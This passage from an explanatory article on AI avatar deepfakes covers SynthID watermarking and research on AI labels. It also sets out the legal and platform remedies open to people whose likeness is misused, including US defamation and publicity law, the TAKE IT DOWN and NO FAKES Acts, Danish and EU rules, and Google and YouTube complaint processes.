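By May 2026, people had used the check in Gemini 50 million times, IT Brief New Zealand reported, and Google had put SynthID on more than 100 billion images and videos. That is one check for every 2,000 marked items. The ratio exaggerates how much people neglect to check, because most generated pictures probably never reach anyone who could be fooled. Still, checking is evidently not yet a habit. The feature had been available for about six months, so people used it fewer than ten million times a month, in an app with hundreds of millions of monthly users.

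Labels have a modest effect on what people believe. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK news headlines, some labelled "AI-generated". The label made people rate headlines as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Labelling an avatar video as AI-made may therefore make viewers slightly less likely to believe a manager's message, even when it is true.

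A video can also influence people who believe its label. In three experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed about 670 participants a deepfake of somebody confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and warned some of them beforehand that it was fake. Most of those who got the warning still relied on the video when they answered questions about the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. The researchers caution that the way they framed the task may explain part of this. Even so, if someone shares their avatar and a friend makes it confess to theft, a label might not clear the person's name.

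Labelling some fakes may also make the rest more convincing. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that people rated unlabelled false headlines as more accurate when other false headlines carried a fact-checker's warning. AI labels could have the same effect if YouTube catches most synthetic videos but misses a few.

### When the owner is the deceiver

In the earlier example, a husband uses an avatar clip to fake an evening at home. The clip shows the account's real owner, so the identity check and the limits on sharing don't stop him. SynthID is the only safeguard that still applies, because he can't turn it off.

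The watermark helps his wife only if she thinks to check for it. The clip arrives in a private chat, probably without a label, and the messaging app may well have removed the Content Credentials. The watermark has probably survived ordinary compression, so Gemini should detect it in both the picture and the sound if she uploads the clip.

He could reply that he only used AI to fix the lighting. The result doesn't rule that out, especially since Google warns that a flagged portion of a video may not contain the mark throughout. She could ask for the original file, whose Content Credentials should show whether AI made the whole clip or just edited it. She could also video-call him, since a personal avatar can't answer a call.

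Suppose a different husband really is at home and uses Omni to brighten a dark video before he sends it. His clip correctly tests positive too, because Omni edited it, but his wife could mistake that result for proof that he lied.

A fake alibi is harder to sustain with the police. They needn't rely on the watermark, because they can demand the suspect's Gemini activity from Google. Unless he has deleted it, that activity could show what prompt he typed and when.

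## What someone can do when their likeness is misused

A watermark can help people prove that a clip of them is AI-made, but it doesn't get the clip taken down or make anyone pay for the damage. For either, they need a law or a company's complaints process, and the right one depends on the kind of harm. For example, US law makes platforms remove a sexual deepfake within 48 hours of a valid request, but sets no such deadline for a fake confession to theft.

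The table shows the main remedy in the US for each kind of wrong.

| Wrong | Example | Main remedy | Who must act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial use of identity | A gym puts a member's likeness in an advert | State right of publicity | The member, by suing |
| Defamation | A clip shows a pharmacist admitting to theft | Defamation claim | The pharmacist, by suing |
| Sexual deepfake | A man posts a fake nude video of his former partner | Removal request, prosecution | The former partner, then regulators and prosecutors |
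| Fraud against others | A clip of a grandson asks his grandmother for money | Fraud law | The grandmother, by telling her bank and the police |
| Loss of control | A stranger posts a realistic clip of a teacher chatting about gardening | A complaint to the platform, or a lawsuit in a few states | The teacher |

When a criminal uses a grandson's face and voice to take his grandmother's money, the grandson can warn his relatives and report the clip, but he may have no loss of his own to claim for.

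A private person can sue for defamation. In most states, they must show that someone told others a damaging falsehood about them and was at least careless about the truth. A clip that viewers would obviously take as a joke isn't a statement of fact, so a visible AI label can help the person who posted it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what users post, so the victim usually has to find out who posted the clip and sue that person.

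### Advertising and the right of publicity

More than half of US states recognise a right of publicity, which gives people control over commercial uses of their identity. California's statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, applies when someone knowingly uses another person's name, voice, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. The victim can claim $750 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus the profits from the use.

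The statute protects everyone, but it is worth much more to celebrities, whose faces have a market price. In 2013, a court approved a settlement under which Facebook paid about $15 each to users whose names and pictures it had shown to their friends in adverts. Some court rulings protect only performers. When Bette Midler sued Ford over a commercial with a sound-alike singer, a federal appeals court ruled for her in 1988 but limited its decision to the distinctive voices of widely known professional singers.

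None of this helps the teacher in the gardening clip, since nobody is selling anything. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 might help the teacher. Musicians campaigned for it, but it protects any individual. It applies to anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person didn't authorise it, and it counts a simulated voice as the person's voice. Illinois has had a similar rule for digital replicas since 1 January 2025.

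Protection for the dead is narrower. California's rules cover only people whose likeness has commercial value, and New York's digital-replica provision covers deceased performers. A widow who objects to new clips of her late husband, a retired plumber, probably has no claim under either law.

### Sexual deepfakes and the 48-hour rule

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, protects ordinary people as fully as performers. Under the Act, it is a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an adult, or a realistic AI forgery of one, without their consent if doing so is intended to cause harm or does. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor.

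Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to run a process for removal requests. They must take down the image and identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (Inside Privacy). Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes the platforms covered as websites, apps and online services where users share their own content.

The person depicted first has to send the platform a signed request that identifies the image and says they didn't consent to its publication. If the platform ignores the request, they can complain through a website the FTC (2026) launched for this purpose. The platform may then have to pay up to $53,088 per violation, but that money doesn't go to the victim. For compensation, the victim has to rely on other laws, such as a California statute that lets people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes.

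The Act covers nudity and sexual conduct, so a fake clip of someone in a bikini or kissing a colleague doesn't qualify. It does help when partners share avatars, because agreeing to the creation of an intimate image doesn't count as agreeing to its publication. A woman who let her husband make such a clip can still demand its removal if he posts it after they separate.

### The proposed NO FAKES Act

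The NO FAKES Act would fill many of the remaining gaps, but it had not become law by early October. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. On 30 September, Blackburn tried to pass it in the Senate by a procedure that a single objection can stop. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected on free speech grounds, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

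The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance. It defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that people can readily identify as that individual. The replica must also show a performance the individual did not actually give, or materially alter one they did. An avatar clip easily fits this definition, and so would an edit like Johnson's spaghetti video.

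Under the bill, a person would be liable for making an unauthorised replica available to the public, not for creating one, so a clip that a friend creates and then deletes wouldn't count. A clip sent only to the victim's sister probably wouldn't either. The person who posts the replica must also know that the individual didn't authorise it, or deliberately avoid finding out. Tech Jack Solutions describes the bill too broadly when it says the bill covers anyone who "produces or distributes" an unauthorised replica.

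An individual who broke the rule would owe $5,000 per work, or the victim's losses and the resulting profits if those came to more. A platform that had made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. Section 230 wouldn't shield platforms, because the bill would be classed as intellectual property law, which section 230 doesn't affect. Platforms could protect themselves by removing a replica after a valid notice, and sites built around users' uploads would also have to block later uploads of the same file.

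The bill would not make Google liable just for offering avatars. It would shield makers of AI tools unless they design or promote a tool mainly for copying specific people without permission. YouTube endorsed an earlier version of the bill in 2025.

### Denmark and Cyprus

Denmark plans to add a similar right to its copyright law. Culture minister Zenia Stampe, who found that someone had turned a picture of her into a video without her consent, announced a new bill on 8 October. The bill still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she hopes it will take effect at the turn of the year. Earlier drafts had start dates of 31 March and 1 July 2026, so her timeline may be optimistic.

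Those drafts contain two protections. One bans sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's physical characteristics without their consent, and the 2025 text from the Danish Parliament extends this protection to foreign citizens. The other protects artistic performances but covers only citizens and residents of the European Economic Area, according to Teilmann-Lock's *Copyright extension* (2025). Consent would remain necessary for 50 years after the person's death, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026).

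The person depicted could report a clip to a platform as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. In *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, the Swedish law firm Lindahl contrasts Denmark's use of copyright law against deepfakes with the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalizes publishing intimate images without consent.

Cyprus's parliament passed a right against deepfake imitations in March, for ordinary people as well as performers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*. That put Cyprus ahead of Denmark, which Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) called the first EU country to protect voice and image in this way.

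### The EU's labelling rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI-generated content to be disclosed, but gives the person depicted no right to have a clip removed or to claim compensation. Companies that supply generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect, which Google does with SynthID. People who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. If the work is evidently satirical, artistic or fictional, they can make the disclosure in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

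These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of AI systems already on the market until February 2027 to meet the marking duty. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May on a shorter extension, to 2 December 2026. The extension didn't cover the duty to disclose deepfakes.

The disclosure duty exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a friend who makes a deepfake out of spite generally doesn't have to disclose it, although an advertising agency would. Anyone can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

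### Complaining to Google or YouTube

Most people will probably start with a company's complaints process, because it is free and doesn't require a lawyer. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans helping to create non-consensual intimate imagery, and impersonating someone without disclosure in order to deceive. An obvious parody may therefore comply with the policy even if the person in it hates it. ConductAtlas' *Deceptive Content Prohibition* summarises the impersonation rule as a ban on impersonating real people, but leaves out the intent to deceive.

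Google also has a form for people who believe someone used its AI to generate or alter their likeness without explicit consent. It covers images and videos made with the Gemini app, so it isn't clear that it covers clips from Flow or Vids. The person must be an adult with a personal Google Account, and must live where Google offers selfie verification. They then have to:

- record a selfie and pass a liveness check
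- give their full legal name and country
- upload the image, or a video of between 4 and 60 seconds

Google's system won't accept the complaint if it classifies the file as not made by Google AI. Removing a clip's watermark may therefore block the victim's complaint, though Google doesn't say how the system checks a file's origin.

The complaint process requires victims to record their face, even if they never wanted Google to have it. If Google upholds the complaint, it may block or restrict the account that made the clip. Victims have to send a separate request to get the clip removed. Google doesn't update people on its investigation, so they may never learn whether the complaint helped.

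A person can use YouTube's privacy process to request the removal of AI-generated content that looks or sounds like them. YouTube considers whether viewers could identify the person, how realistic the video is, and whether it is parody or has some other public interest. The uploader usually gets 48 hours to deal with the complaint before YouTube reviews it.

YouTube's likeness detection tool helps people find videos that use their face without their knowledge, much as its Content ID system finds copyrighted music. Users verify their identity with an official document and a selfie video, then review the matches and decide whether to request removal. YouTube began offering the tool to creators in its partner programme in October 2025 and has widened access since. At launch it searched for faces but not voices, so it would have missed a video that used only a person's cloned voice.

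About four million creators were eligible by March 2026. That month, Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, said creators requested very few removals because most of what they found was harmless or even good for their business. This is some evidence that creators tolerate many deepfakes of themselves, but it is poor evidence about private individuals, who gain nothing from extra publicity.

The public also can't learn from complaints how often people misuse Gemini avatars, because Google keeps the outcomes private. Reviewers' tests, including the PCWorld confession, show what the tool permits, but they aren't cases of misuse. News reports would miss many cases. Victims may never see a clip that circulates in a private chat, and those who do can't easily tell whether it came from an avatar or an uploaded photo.

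### A false confession made with a shared avatar

Priya, an invented pharmacist in Nashville, shares her avatar with Owen, a former colleague, so that he can make a video for a friend's leaving party. He makes a clip in which she calmly admits to stealing painkillers from work. He posts it publicly on YouTube and sends it to a group chat that includes her manager.

Priya removes Owen's access to her avatar, but the confession stays online. She should save the clip, its link and the messages about the party, then tell Owen in writing to take it down. That written request makes it much harder for him to claim later that he thought she approved.

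Asking YouTube to remove the clip is probably her fastest option, since the clip is realistic and accuses her of a crime, and she isn't a public figure. But YouTube can't remove it from the group chat, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't apply because the clip isn't sexual.

Google's form may not help her. It requires that Owen made the clip without her "explicit consent", and Google has a record of her inviting him to use her avatar. A reviewer who treats that invitation as consent to any clip would reject the complaint. It would be more sensible to ask whether she agreed to this particular clip, but Google doesn't state on the form which test it applies.

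She has a fairly good defamation claim if colleagues believed the clip. In Tennessee she must prove actual injury, such as a lost job or damaged reputation, and she has at most a year to sue. Owen will argue that she consented, but under the usual American rule, consent defeats the claim only if she knew the exact words or had reason to know that they might be defamatory. An invitation to make a party video meets neither condition.

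The ELVIS Act looks like a better fit, because Priya wouldn't have to show that anyone believed the clip. But she would have to prove that Owen knew the use was unauthorised, and he could point to the invitation as an excuse. Withdrawing access doesn't change what he knew when he first posted the clip, though he would no longer have that excuse if he posted it again after her message.

If the NO FAKES Act were in force, Owen would have trouble relying on the invitation as a licence. The bill requires a signed, written licence with a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses", and an invitation to use an avatar doesn't describe any. He could still say he honestly believed he had permission. If he deleted the clip promptly after learning he didn't have it, he would probably owe nothing.

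Suppose instead that Priya had signed a licence for "comic confessions on YouTube". Under the bill, Owen could keep the clip up even after the licence ended, as long as he followed its terms. Anyone who licenses a specific use should therefore also agree in writing on when existing clips must come down.

### Should likeness rights be stronger?

The best argument for a stronger right is that people should decide whether they appear in realistic video, even when they can't prove any loss. The teacher in the gardening clip has lost that choice and may have to explain to parents that she never made the video. A stranger can produce such a clip in minutes, but she would need a lawyer to sue, and a court might value the damage at nothing. Fixed damages of $5,000, plus legal fees if she wins, would make her claim worth bringing. A duty to remove the clip would help her even if she never sued.

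Critics worry most about parody. Cruz asked whether the AI videos that President Trump shares, or satire from The Onion, could break the law. The bill exempts satire, parody, commentary and criticism, unless the replica shows sexually explicit conduct. But a platform has to decide quickly whether a joke qualifies, and removing it is safer than risking a lawsuit. To have it restored, the person who posted it needs a notarized signature and must then wait at least 14 days. If a platform removed a parody of a candidate ten days before an election, the parody would stay offline until after the vote.

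Lying in a removal notice could cost the sender $25,000, which should deter some abuse, but the injured person would have to sue to collect. Courts have also been wary of similar laws. In 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes that the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris had challenged.

The bill lets a broadcaster show a fake clip in a news report about that clip. But a private user who reposts the same file with the caption "this is fake" may have it blocked, because a platform that has received a notice must block matching copies, and its software may not take the caption into account.

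Denmark's draft also exempts satire and social criticism, but not misinformation that could seriously endanger others' rights or interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports a similar limit in the October bill. These rules would allow a joke about a minister but ban a believable fake of her announcing a bank closure. Platforms would often have to be the first to judge the harder cases in between.

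Some scholars object to treating a face as property. In *Copyright or personality rights?*, Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) argue that Denmark's proposal is fundamentally flawed, and Verfassungsblog warns that people could end up transferring rights in their own face. The American bill partly prevents this by banning outright transfers during a person's lifetime. It still allows licences of up to ten years, so a 20-year-old actor could sign a ten-year licence before anyone knows what it is worth.

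A law that covered only realistic clips of private people would avoid many of these problems. It could require quick removal, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act does for sexual images, and let whoever posted the clip appeal without a notary. Comedians could still mock presidents, and Priya and the teacher would get most of what they need.
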